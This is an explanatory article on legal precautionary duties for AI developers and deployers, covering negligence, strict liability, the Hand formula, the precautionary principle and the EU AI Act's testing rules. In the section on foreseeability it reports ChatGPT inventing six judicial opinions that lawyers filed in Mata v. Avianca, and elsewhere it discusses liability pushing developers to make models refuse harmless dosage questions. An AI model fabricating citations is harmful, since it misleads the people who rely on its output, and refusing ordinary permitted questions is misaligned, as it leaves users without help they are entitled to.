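# Precautionary duties for AI developers: testing, monitoring, and correcting errors and bias

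## What precautionary duties are and why they are proposed for AI

A precautionary duty is a legal obligation to take stated steps against a harm before it occurs. Courts, statutes, and professional bodies can all impose one. Proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) would require those who build or use a system to test it before release, monitor how it performs afterwards, and promptly correct the errors and bias that turn up. Bias here means error that affects one group of people more than others. The European Union has written a version of these duties into law, though the main part of that law does not apply until December 2027.

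Facial analysis software is a standard example of the problem precautionary duties are meant to address. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a study of commercial programs that classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. *The Developing Law of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) reports their finding that programs trained on white men's faces did markedly worse on Black women. Outside researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found this when the products were already on the market.

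A vendor could have found the fault before the first sale with existing methods, by testing the program on a set of photographs that included enough Black women and counting the errors for each group separately. A single accuracy figure would have hidden the problem. If Black women made up 5% of the test photographs and the program got a third of them wrong but everyone else right, it would still score above 98%. A vendor that skipped the test could have caught the fault later by sorting the program's errors by group, then retrained it on a wider range of faces.

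Each of those missed chances corresponds to a duty. The duty to test requires checking, before release, how the system performs at its intended task and on the people it will affect. The duty to monitor requires continuing to collect and review data on the system in use, which EU law calls post-market monitoring. The duty to correct requires fixing a fault within a reasonable time of finding it, or issuing a warning or withdrawing the system if no fix is ready. Some of this work falls to the developer, the person or company that builds the system and makes it available ("provider" in EU law), and some to the deployer, such as a hospital, bank or employer, that uses the system in its own work.

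### Negligence and strict liability

Much of the thinking behind these duties comes from tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when they suffer certain kinds of wrong. The most general tort is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant must prove four things. First, the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people in the claimant's position. Second, the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than the law requires. Courts often set this standard of care by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Third, the breach caused the harm. Fourth, the harm is of a kind the law compensates.

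Suppose a hospital uses a program to read scans. It buys a new scanner without checking whether the program still works with the new images, and the program misses a patient's tumour. A court could well find that skipping the check breached the hospital's duty of care to the patient. The patient must then show that the check would have exposed the fault and led to earlier treatment, and that the delay made the illness worse. If the check would have missed the fault, the claim fails for lack of causation, however careless the hospital was.

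The usual test of causation, the but-for test, is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. It gives odd results when a harm has several causes. Suppose two faulty screening programs each reject the same job applicant, and either rejection would have been enough to lose them the job. The applicant would still have lost the job without one of the programs, so under the but-for test neither caused the loss. In *A 'Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach' to Legal Responsibility for AI*, the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen describes an alternative that some theorists prefer, which is whether the conduct was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Both programs meet that test. In civil cases, the claimant needs to prove causation only on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

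Duties to monitor and repair AI are hard to fit within negligence law because failing to do either is an omission, and tort law is generally reluctant to hold people liable for omissions. Ulgen lists the exceptions in English law. A person who creates a source of danger may have to guard against it, like the defendant in a 1935 case who left a horse unattended in a busy street. A duty to act may also fall on someone who takes on responsibility for another's welfare, as a naval officer did by arranging for an unconscious, drunken sailor to be taken to his room. Ulgen regards the general rule as a policy choice in favour of individual freedom, and argues that the law could choose differently for the programmers, manufacturers and operators of AI.

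For testing, the obstacle is probably smaller than this suggests, because selling an untested product is an act, and a court can treat the sale itself as careless. The difficulty is greater when a company sells a product and then stops monitoring it. A claimant must then rely on the exception for people who create a danger, or on a statute that explicitly imposes the duty.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm whether or not it was careful. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts convened by the European Commission, gives an example in its report *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019). The sensors of an AI-driven factory robot malfunction, and the robot leaves its path, exits the building and runs into a passer-by. The experts think the passer-by should be able to recover compensation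 from the factory without showing that anyone there was at fault. The claimant must still prove injury and causation and, in a claim against a manufacturer for a faulty product, ordinarily a defect.

The two kinds of liability can apply to the same accident. In another of the Expert Group's examples, a retailer keeps delivering by drone through a foreseeable storm, and a falling drone badly injures someone. The retailer may be strictly liable for the risks inherent in flying drones, and may also be at fault for failing to ground them.

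### Rules that act before harm

Both kinds of liability apply after somebody has been hurt. The prospect of paying damages may well make a company careful in advance, but the law leaves it to work out what careful means. Kaminski contrasts this with risk regulation, in which an expert agency usually sets and enforces rules meant to reduce harm across a whole population before it happens. Food, medicines, the environment and banking are all regulated this way. Such regulation aims to steer a technology as people develop it, and offers little compensation to individual victims.

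Precautionary duties can arise under both regulation and liability law, which causes a good deal of confusion in discussions of them. A legislature can order developers to test and let a regulator fine those who do not, even if no one has been harmed. A court can also decide after an injury that a reasonable developer would have tested. The required step may be the same in both cases, but they differ in who enforces it, when, and whether someone must have been harmed.

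Ulgen takes a related distinction from the legal philosopher Peter Cane, between historic responsibility, which concerns who is answerable for past harm, and prospective responsibility, which assigns tasks for the future. Tort law mostly concerns historic responsibility. A court can sometimes issue an injunction before any damage occurs, but only if the harm is imminent. Criminal law applies much more readily to risk alone. For example, a speeding driver commits an offence without hitting anyone. A developer could likewise breach a statutory duty to test without causing any harm.

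Kaminski also raises an objection that applies to nearly every proposal of this type. Rules about testing and repair are based on the assumption that the system should be in use and only needs improving. Kaminski calls this tendency "techno-correctionist", a term from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. A facial recognition program that works equally well on everyone is also more effective for surveillance, and testing its accuracy cannot settle whether the police should have it. This is a good objection to treating the three duties as a complete law of AI. It has less force against the duties themselves, since a legislature can ban some uses and require care in the rest, and Kaminski argues that well-designed risk regulation should include elements of both precaution and liability.

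### The features of AI behind the proposals

Cars, drugs and lifts are also dangerous, and the Expert Group says that novelty alone does not justify strict liability. But it lists seven characteristics of new digital technologies that cause problems for existing law: complexity, opacity, openness, autonomy, limited predictability, reliance on data, and vulnerability to attack. Of these, opacity matters most for precautionary duties, along with the way systems change after release. Scale also matters, as Kaminski stresses.

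Opacity means that outsiders often cannot tell why a system produced a given result, and sometimes insiders cannot either. A person whom a program turns down for a loan sees only the refusal, which may be correct or may reflect a mistake the program makes about everyone from that postcode. Only a party that can run the program on many cases and compare the results is likely to find out, and that party is usually the developer or the deployer. This is an argument for making them responsible for checking. It also explains why so many proposals include rules on record-keeping and the burden of proof.

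Safety rules built around the moment of sale work less well for AI systems, because their performance can change after release. Developers send out updates, and some systems go on learning while in use. Even a program that nobody alters can get worse because the conditions around it have changed, as with the hospital's new scanner. Drift is the general name for a change in a system's performance after release because the data, the users or the system itself has changed. A test measures performance only on the day it is run, so if the system or its surroundings can change a week later, a duty to test gives little protection without a duty to monitor.

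A faulty program also makes the same error wherever anyone runs it, whereas a careless doctor harms only that doctor's own patients. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects one applicant in 200, and employers use it to screen two million applicants. It would wrongly reject 10,000 people, each of whom would lose only a chance at a job, and hardly any of them would hire a lawyer. Kaminski observes that AI harms tend to be systemic, hard to trace to a cause, and sometimes still only risks of future harm. These features make lawsuits a weak remedy and regulation more attractive. Running the same program everywhere also has an advantage, because one good test covers every copy and one correction can repair them all.

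Errors can also pass from one product to another. While working on international AI standards in 2018, Ulgen found that WordNet, a database of related words and concepts, listed Kipling's phrase "the white man's burden" as a type of obligation. A developer who builds on such a resource may adopt its prejudice without noticing. Ulgen suggests that a system could come to treat obligation as the imposition of one party's will and behave coercively. This is speculative, and the article gives no example of it, but developers should still check the parts they did not make themselves.

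### The Expert Group's division of duties

The Expert Group set out its version in findings 16 and 17. Finding 16 covers operators, the Group's term for whoever controls the risk of a technology and benefits from running it, usually the deployer. Operators should have to choose the right system for the task and for their own skills, monitor it, and maintain it. Finding 17 covers producers, roughly the developers. They should have to design, describe and market their products so that operators can carry out those duties, and adequately monitor the products once they are in circulation.

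An airline example shows how the two findings fit together. The airline buys a plane whose autopilot contains a new AI component. In very exceptional circumstances, the component will crash the plane unless the pilot switches it off by hand. The airline has to learn about this feature, monitor the plane, train its pilots and make sure they share their experiences. It can't do this unless the manufacturer tells it about the risk, so the manufacturer has to alert the airline, possibly offer the training, and monitor the system itself. The experts reason that advanced technology makes it harder for operators to develop the necessary skills. In their view, operators should still bear the risk of lacking those skills, but it would be unfair to leave producers out.

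Little of this was new in 2019, as the Group acknowledged. Operators of older machinery already had duties of selection, supervision and maintenance, and many national legal systems in Europe already required producers to monitor what they had sold. Courts in many countries had also raised the standard of care so high that fault liability was hard to tell apart from strict liability. The Group's new claim was that these duties matter more when a product depends on a changing digital environment, for instance one where new malicious software keeps appearing.

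Neither finding includes an explicit duty to test systems before release or to correct them. A duty to test has to be inferred from the producer's duty regarding design and the operator's duty to choose the right system. Correction is covered partly by maintenance, which the Group takes to include safety checks and repair, and partly by a separate proposal on strict liability. Under that proposal, a producer would be liable for defects that arise after sale, as long as it still controls the updates. These include defects introduced by a bad update and defects that persist because the producer failed to provide a required update. The producer's incentive to correct defects would therefore come mainly from having to pay for those left uncorrected.

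The Group would reserve strict liability for operators of technologies that may typically cause significant harm and that people run in non-private environments. It had in mind objects above a certain weight and speed, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. It also noted that existing strict liability typically covers physical harm to people and property, not purely financial loss. A biased hiring or lending program is not a moving object and does not cause physical harm. The liability of an employer or bank that uses one would therefore depend mainly on the fault-based duties to select, monitor and maintain it, yet the Group described those duties only briefly.

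### Ulgen's lifecycle approach

Ulgen, who was a reader in international law and ethics at Birmingham City University when the article appeared, asks for more than the Expert Group did and covers more of a system's life. Ulgen starts from the premise that an AI system can cause harm but cannot be held responsible for it, so a person or company must be responsible at every stage from design to the period after deployment. Like the Expert Group, Ulgen rejects making AI systems legal persons. People design and deploy these systems, and the law can attribute the harm to them.

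The article then compares three models of liability. A permissive model lets developers release what they like and leaves society to bear the harm, which Ulgen dismisses as a surrender to profiteering. A precautionary model restricts or forbids AI where the risks are serious and uncertain. Some writers take this to mean a ban on autonomous systems, but Ulgen reads it as a demand for caution that may stop well short of a ban, based on the precautionary principle in environmental law. A strict liability model accepts the risks and makes those who profit from the technology liable for them. Ulgen combines the precautionary and strict liability models.

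Under this combination, programmers, engineers and other computing professionals carry what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called role responsibility: specific duties that come with a position. Ulgen finds these duties in existing professional codes. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, tells its members that a machine learning system whose future risks they cannot reliably predict "requires frequent reassessment of risk as the system evolves in use", and that they should not deploy it without this reassessment. Manufacturers, operators and owners carry liability responsibility, meaning that they can be sanctioned for a harm because of their connection to it. Ulgen favours strict liability for them, though perhaps only for systems in public spaces that could do significant harm, so that manufacturers do not abandon whole industries.

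The obligations in between apply throughout the system's life. Developers would have to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, what it is for, and how to opt out. They would also have to protect privacy and other fundamental rights, disclose what the system cannot do, and keep it out of settings where those limits are likely to cause harm. A human should make any decision that calls for judgement the system cannot exercise. Before deployment, a risk assessment should determine whether the system is too dangerous for a particular use, such as healthcare or employment.

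Combining the two models makes sense because each supplies something the other lacks. Strict liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm but does not specify how, and it does nothing about harms for which nobody sues. A precautionary duty specifies what the company must do, and a regulator can enforce it even if nobody has been harmed, but it does not compensate people injured by a system that was well tested. The proposal's weakness is that Ulgen does not say how high a risk is too high, how often "frequent" reassessment has to happen, or what a developer must do after finding a fault in a system that thousands of people already use. A law that carries penalties has to specify these details, though a professional code can leave them to conscience.

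### The EU AI Act

The most ambitious attempt to spell out these duties is the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which became law in 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, requires transparency for certain others, and leaves minimal-risk systems alone. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is used in a listed sensitive field, such as employment or credit, or if it is a product that EU law already regulates or a safety component of one. Providers must test high-risk systems, monitor them once they are on the market, and take corrective action when a system fails to comply. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

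The Act's bans began to apply in February 2025, its chapter on general-purpose models in August 2025, and most other rules on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to delay the high-risk rules shortly before they were due. The rules for the listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay was partly because the technical standards were not ready, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

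These standards matter because the Act is written in general terms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications. Europe's standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a provider who follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

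By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard, EN 18286. It covers the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems, meaning its internal procedures and how it maintains them. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard in support of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

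Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published documents from the committee responsible and 35 in development. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, and only EN 18286 carried the presumption of compliance. The standard on risk management, which bears more directly on what a developer must check before release, was still a draft, and the German standards body DIN (2026) was taking public comments on it until 11 November 2026. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and pointed developers to a code of practice instead.

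## How the law decides how much care is enough

A developer can always run another test, and a deployer can always check another result, so negligence law needs a way to decide when someone has done enough. The best-known method in American law comes from a case about an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. A tug's crew adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier, and the barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. The barge sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore the previous afternoon. Had he been on board, he could have reported the leak, and nearby tugs could have pumped out the water. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame.

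### The Hand formula

Judge Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, set out the test in algebra. Omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) times the resulting loss (L). Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges, an owner should keep a bargee on board during daylight working hours. The owner had not done so, and therefore recovered only part of its loss.

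Few precautions eliminate a risk, so in practice P has to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of causing a $50 million loss in the coming year, and another round of tests would cost $400,000 and cut that chance to 1%. The tests would save $500,000 on average (1% of $50 million), which is more than they cost, so skipping them would be negligent.

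But nobody knows that the cut is exactly one point. Suppose the developer's engineers can say only that it lies between 0.2 and 1.8 points. The average saving is then between $100,000 and $900,000. The verdict changes at 0.8 points, where the saving equals the cost, and the engineers' range extends well to either side of that figure.

Records of past losses would be of limited help. If the developer watched 100 such systems for a year, it would see two or more losses about 26% of the time if each system's true chance of a loss was 1%, and about 60% of the time if it was 2%. A year with two losses would therefore leave it unsure which figure was right. A court looking back after an accident has the same problem, and it knows that the accident happened, which makes any earlier estimate of a low risk look foolish.

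The other two quantities, B and L, are also open to argument. B includes losses to users as well as the developer's own costs. If the extra tests delay a useful product and its users lose $150,000 of benefit, the burden rises to $550,000 and the developer may skip the round. L includes harm to everyone affected, whether or not they would sue, and some of that harm has no obvious price, such as losing a job opportunity because of one's race.

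Even with rough numbers, the formula gives a reason to stop testing at some point. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) applies it to AI systems that act with little or no human oversight. These systems will always make some errors, and each further gain in accuracy takes more data and time than the last. In the example, a second extra round might also cost $400,000 but cut the chance only from 1% to 0.5%. That round would save $250,000 on average, less than it would cost, so a reasonable developer could leave it out.

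Herbosch adds that the required care depends on which errors a system makes. A program that reads scans can raise a false alarm about a healthy patient or miss a tumour. Missing a tumour usually does far more harm, so preventing it justifies more spending. But a program that flags nearly every scan is useless, because doctors must then read them all anyway. Similarly, a deployer could prevent most errors by checking every output by hand, but it would lose the savings that led it to buy the system.

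One simple way to judge whether a developer took enough care is to check whether its system outperforms a human. Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar, has suggested sparing the makers of self-driving cars from liability if the cars are at least twice as safe as human drivers. Herbosch is wary of treating human performance as the standard. Hospitals often keep no record of how many scans their doctors misread, so there may be no human error rate to compare with. A system that does slightly worse than a person may still be worth using if it is much cheaper or reaches people who would otherwise get no service. As AI improves, matching a human may also stop being good enough.

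### Industry custom

Developers accused of carelessness will often reply that they did what everyone else in the industry does. Hand had rejected that defence fifteen years before the barge case, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs each lost a coal barge in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied one at the time, although a suitable set was cheap. Hand still held the owners liable. He wrote that reasonable care is usually common practice, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that the courts ultimately decide what care is required.

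The rule is important for a young industry with few settled customs. Suppose that no vendor of facial analysis software in 2017 counted its errors separately for Black women. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could still find that a reasonable vendor would have done so, because the test was cheap and the method well known. Custom is still useful evidence for either side. If every competitor runs a test, a developer that skips it will struggle to argue that the burden was too great.

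The same reasoning can oblige people to use AI. Herbosch argues that where a system used with proper oversight does better than people, refusing to use it could be negligent. A Canadian court took a small step in this direction when it refused to let a lawyer recover the cost of hours that AI research tools would have saved. But that dispute was about fees, and nobody had to show that the lawyer was careless.

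### A professional standard for AI developers

Medicine is the traditional exception to *The T.J. Hooper*. In a malpractice case, the jury decides whether the doctor departed from the profession's customary practice, and it cannot find the custom itself unreasonable. Other doctors testify to what the custom is. A doctor may also follow a recognised school of thought that most of the profession rejects. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) considers whether the people who build AI models should get the same treatment.

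Under a professional standard, the occupation's customary care determines how much care is enough, instead of a jury. Choi points out that this can demand either more or less care than a jury would. Choi would let an occupation set its own standard only if its science is uncertain enough to require a lot of judgement, even competent practitioners often have bad outcomes, and society cannot do without the service. For example, some patients die however well their doctors treat them, and a jury that sees only the death may blame the doctor unfairly. On this account, licences and codes of ethics are neither necessary nor sufficient for an occupation to qualify.

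AI development fits the description only in part. Developers choose a network's structure and training settings largely by trial and error, copying what has worked before. But training itself runs automatically, and developers can measure the result by counting errors on data held back from training. Ordinary software is harder to judge, because a program can fail at any point along millions of paths, and passing one test is weak evidence that it will pass the next. Choi therefore expects experts to agree on baseline practices for AI sooner than they have for software. The measurements have serious limits, since systems often do worse in the real world than on held-back data. Some harmful errors are also unavoidable, because a model only approximates the world.

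Choi concluded in 2024 that society did not yet need AI, and compared AI with early aviation. In 1938 the first *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, classed flying as ultrahazardous, partly because it was not yet a common or essential way to travel. Airlines and pilots therefore faced strict liability for crashes. Choi recommends strict liability for AI too, until it becomes an ordinary part of life. After that, courts would apply the professional standard where experts still disagree, and ordinary reasonable care where they agree.

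The facial analysis example shows the drawback of the professional standard. If no vendor counted errors by group, a jury could not find one careless for failing to do so, because it followed the custom. The developers who most need outside pressure would be setting their own standard. Choi acknowledges the problem, noting that many of the field's leaders have warned that its work could endanger humanity, which weakens the case for letting it govern itself. Choi's use of expert agreement to decide where the professional standard applies is sensible for choices such as a network's structure. It is much less attractive for deciding whom to test a system on, where the disagreement may be about who should bear the burden.

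### Ramakrishnan's case for ordinary negligence

Most legal scholars writing about AI liability have wanted a stricter standard than negligence, often with self-driving cars or medical devices in mind. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents. People already use these models as programmers, research assistants and customer-service agents. This wide use also weakens Choi's comparison with early aviation, although a widely used technology isn't necessarily essential.

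Ramakrishnan's first objection to strict liability concerns misuse. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a digital wallet and steal the money in it. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to compensate the victim. Or suppose a university carelessly adapts a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the original developer pay unless the developer had some reason to distrust the university. Unlike the maker of a narrow system, the maker of a general one cannot list most of the ways people might misuse it, and it will struggle to insure against risks it cannot list.

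The strongest argument against strict liability is that much of a model's benefit can go to people other than its developer. The developer captures only part of the model's value, through fees, but strict liability would make it pay for all of the harm. For example, a model may answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine, and a few users may use the answers to hurt themselves. If the developer must pay each time, its safest course is to make the model refuse, and the many people who wanted to avoid an overdose get no help. Making the developer pay only when answering was unreasonable would bring its interests much closer to the public's.

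One reply is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it does should close, as an English judge said in 1880. Another reply, from the legal scholars Steven Shavell and Gabriel Weil, is that governments should keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to block the dosage answer. Only a subsidy for giving particular answers in particular circumstances would help, and it would be hard for any government to run.

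Weil and others would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan finds the boundary hard to draw, because attacking a power grid autonomously, finding flaws in sophisticated code, and finding flaws in simple code differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause. Courts can weigh that harm directly under negligence law. There may also be good reasons to release a dangerous capability, for instance when attackers already have it and defenders need it. A further obstacle in American courts is that, under the current *Restatement*, an activity in common use cannot count as abnormally dangerous.

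The case against strict liability is strongest for general-purpose models with millions of uses. It is weaker for a hiring or credit program, because the employer or bank that buys one gets most of the benefit and pays for it. Making the seller pay for wrongful rejections would therefore deprive others of much less value. Herbosch wants to keep existing tort law with some adjustments, but thinks strict liability probably suits highly complex applications such as self-driving cars.

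Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence law usually imposes no duty of care to avoid purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a carelessly built sales agent may have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release an AI agent that does things which would be torts or crimes if a person did them. The proposal also includes a malfunction doctrine that would make carelessness easier to prove. Ramakrishnan still considers it urgent to regulate before harm occurs, partly because the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to look for risks.

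### Whether harm from opaque systems is foreseeable

Negligence covers only risks that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Some scholars argue that this frees AI developers and deployers from liability, because nobody can predict what an opaque system will do. Herbosch replies that the law requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable. A hospital cannot know which scan its program will misread, but it can foresee that the program will misread some and that patients will suffer, a kind of risk that medicine has always involved.

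Herbosch limits this answer to systems that perform specific tasks, and accepts that it may not work for future systems with human-like general abilities, which could cause harm in ways nobody imagined. The distinction is already becoming less clear, as Ramakrishnan's point about misuse implies. But developers of general models have identified many of the main dangers themselves. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one model had reached that point. A company that has published such a finding can hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

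Invented legal citations are a good test of the defence that an error was unforeseeable. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. They and lawyers in other early cases said they had not known that an AI system could do this. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that such fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk. The paper supports this with a mathematical model of attention, the operation by which a language model decides how much weight to give each earlier piece of text.

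The model is deliberately tiny, with one attention unit where a real system has many. It sorts text into four types: neutral facts, correct law, an unsettled legal question, and falsehood. Each type has fixed coordinates. At every step, the model takes a weighted average of the text so far and produces whichever type scores highest against that average. Given a prompt of facts and an unsettled question, it repeats facts twice, states correct law six times, and then invents a case. The researchers conclude that the unsettled question draws the model towards the falsehood, and that a lawyer who checks the opening paragraphs may relax just before the falsehood appears.

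The researchers' coordinates contradict the last claim. Before weighting, each piece of correct law in the average adds 0.72 to the score for a falsehood and 0.64 to the score for further correct law. Each piece of the unsettled question subtracts 0.28 from the score for a falsehood and 0.16 from the score for correct law. So the build-up of correct text brings on the invention, and the unsettled question delays it. The researchers chose these coordinates for illustration rather than measuring them in a working system. The model shows that a simple mechanism can switch abruptly from truth to falsehood, but it is poor evidence of when real systems do so.

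The legal conclusion holds without it, as Restrepo and colleagues largely accept. A fault can be foreseeable without following a calculable rule. An insurer can foresee that some houses will burn down this year without knowing which ones. Lawyers could foresee invented citations once *Mata* became notorious, and in 2024 the American Bar Association and several state bars told them to understand the limits of these tools before using them. Looking up a citation takes minutes and a false one can ruin a case, so under the Hand formula the burden of checking is far below the expected loss.

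Foreseeability changes over time. A harm that surprises everyone in the first incident is foreseeable by the second, at least to anyone paying attention. A developer that collected no reports of failures could try to use its ignorance as a defence, unless the law also required it to monitor its system.

### The precautionary principle

The Hand formula needs an estimate of the probability of harm. The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, is meant for cases where no good estimate exists. Its weak form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a statement of principles that governments adopted at a United Nations conference. Under this form, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

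Hardly anyone disagrees with the weak form, and it adds little to the formula because the developer must still work out whether a precaution is worth its cost. In the testing example, the developer could not skip the extra round just because its engineers were unsure how much it would help. If every figure between 0.2 and 1.8 points is equally likely, the average is 1 point, worth $500,000, so the developer should pay for the $400,000 round.

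The strong form reverses the usual burden of proof. In a negligence case, the injured person must normally prove that the developer was careless. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists declared that the proponent of a risky activity should bear the burden of proof, rather than the public. Applied to AI, this would mean that nobody could release a system until they had shown it to be safe. Ulgen's demand for caution short of a ban lies somewhere between the two forms.

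The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some possible harm. Keeping a new drug off the market protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. Rejecting nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They fear vivid or new dangers and feel losses more keenly than benefits they never received.

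Delay can cause harm that is easy to miss. Suppose a diagnostic program would save 100 lives a year and cause ten deaths through its errors. Each year spent proving it safer would mean 90 more deaths on balance, unless the extra work prevented enough later deaths to make up for them. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that a 1962 American law requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked had more than halved the number reaching the market each year. Later researchers attributed part of the fall to other causes, since new drugs had become scarcer in other countries too. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer largely through trial and error. A rule against any trial that might go wrong therefore also stops people from learning from errors.

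These are good objections to a general rule, but they are weaker when the harm is irreversible or catastrophic. A developer that waits can usually release its system later, whereas some harms cannot be undone, so it may be worth giving up some benefits now to keep the choice open. Sunstein accepts this and supports a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks. Small risks also add up over time. A 1% yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone becomes a 63% chance over a century, and nobody would be left to learn from the error or collect damages.

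The argument for guarding against the worst case can be pushed too far, because almost any activity could conceivably lead to disaster, and so could almost any ban. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), sets four conditions for basing a decision on the worst case: the possible outcomes are realistic, there are no reliable probabilities for them, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they give up by being careful. The last condition would be hard to meet for a diagnostic program that saves lives.

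By these criteria, a hiring program does not call for the strong form. Its errors can do lasting damage to people's careers, but the employer can withdraw it and a court can award compensation. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is a much better candidate, especially if the developer plans to publish its weights, the numbers that make the model work. Once they are published, the developer cannot recall the copies. As Ramakrishnan points out, withholding a model may still leave people less able to protect themselves. But when the possible loss is that large, it is reasonable to expect the developer to produce evidence of safety before release.

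The EU AI Act applies one element of the strong form more widely. Providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, will have to show that they meet the Act's requirements before putting a system on the market, though they can often carry out the assessment themselves. They have to show that the risks remaining after their precautions are acceptable, not that the system is harmless.

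## Testing before release

A provider can hardly show that a system's remaining risks are acceptable without testing it. Suppose a company has built a program that analyses emergency calls and flags those that need a crew at once. The EU AI Act treats sorting emergency calls as high-risk, so once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to test the program before selling it. Most of the testing rules are in Article 9. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives their wording after the July 2026 amendments. Together with Articles 15 and 43, these rules make up a procedure of roughly six steps.

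### The six steps

The company begins by stating the program's intended purpose, because the later requirements refer to it. The Act defines this as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the conditions of use. Here the purpose might be to flag urgent calls in German, in control rooms where a dispatcher also hears every call. A narrow purpose makes the test easier to pass, but because sales material counts, the company could not test the program only in German and then advertise it for every language.

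This step is harder when a system's functions grow after release. In the AI Airlock scheme, the UK medicines regulator works through regulatory problems with the makers of medical AI. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists three critical and unresolved problems, including how to define, maintain and enforce the intended purpose of systems whose functions grow.

Next, the company chooses its measures and pass marks. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The company might decide that the program must miss fewer than one urgent call in 1,000, with 95% confidence, and flag no more than a fifth of the other calls. It needs the second limit because a program could meet the first by flagging every call. Setting the pass marks in advance stops the company from seeing ten misses in 3,000 calls and then deciding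 that ten is acceptable.

The Act contains no such figures. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires only an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means that a system keeps working despite errors and faults. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* reproduces a further paragraph that requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Until benchmarks or the missing technical standards exist, each provider sets its own pass mark, and a regulator will find it hard to prove that a lenient one is unlawful.

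The company then needs recordings that it did not use for training. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation, and Article 10 requires the data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. Holding back a random tenth of the recordings is not enough, because ten people may ring about the same fire in a block of flats. If some of those calls are used for training and the rest for testing, the program may do well on the test because it has memorised the address. It is safer to put all the calls about one incident in either the training set or the test set, and to test on control rooms and months that do not appear in the training data. Providers must also consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, so the test should include calls from children.

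Article 9 also allows tests in real-world conditions. The company could run the program on live calls without showing its flags to the dispatchers, then compare the flags with what the crews found on arrival.

The company must also consider how people might misuse the program. An understaffed control room could stop listening to calls the program does not flag, or could use it for Turkish speakers. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and Article 15 also covers deliberate attacks, such as inputs designed to make a model err. Article 9 is unclear about whether providers must reduce the risks of misuse. One paragraph requires measures only against risks that arise in the intended use, while a later one requires providers to reduce all the risks they have evaluated, including misuse, as far as technically feasible. The later paragraph is the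 more sensible guide, since evaluating misuse would achieve nothing if providers did not have to act on the results.

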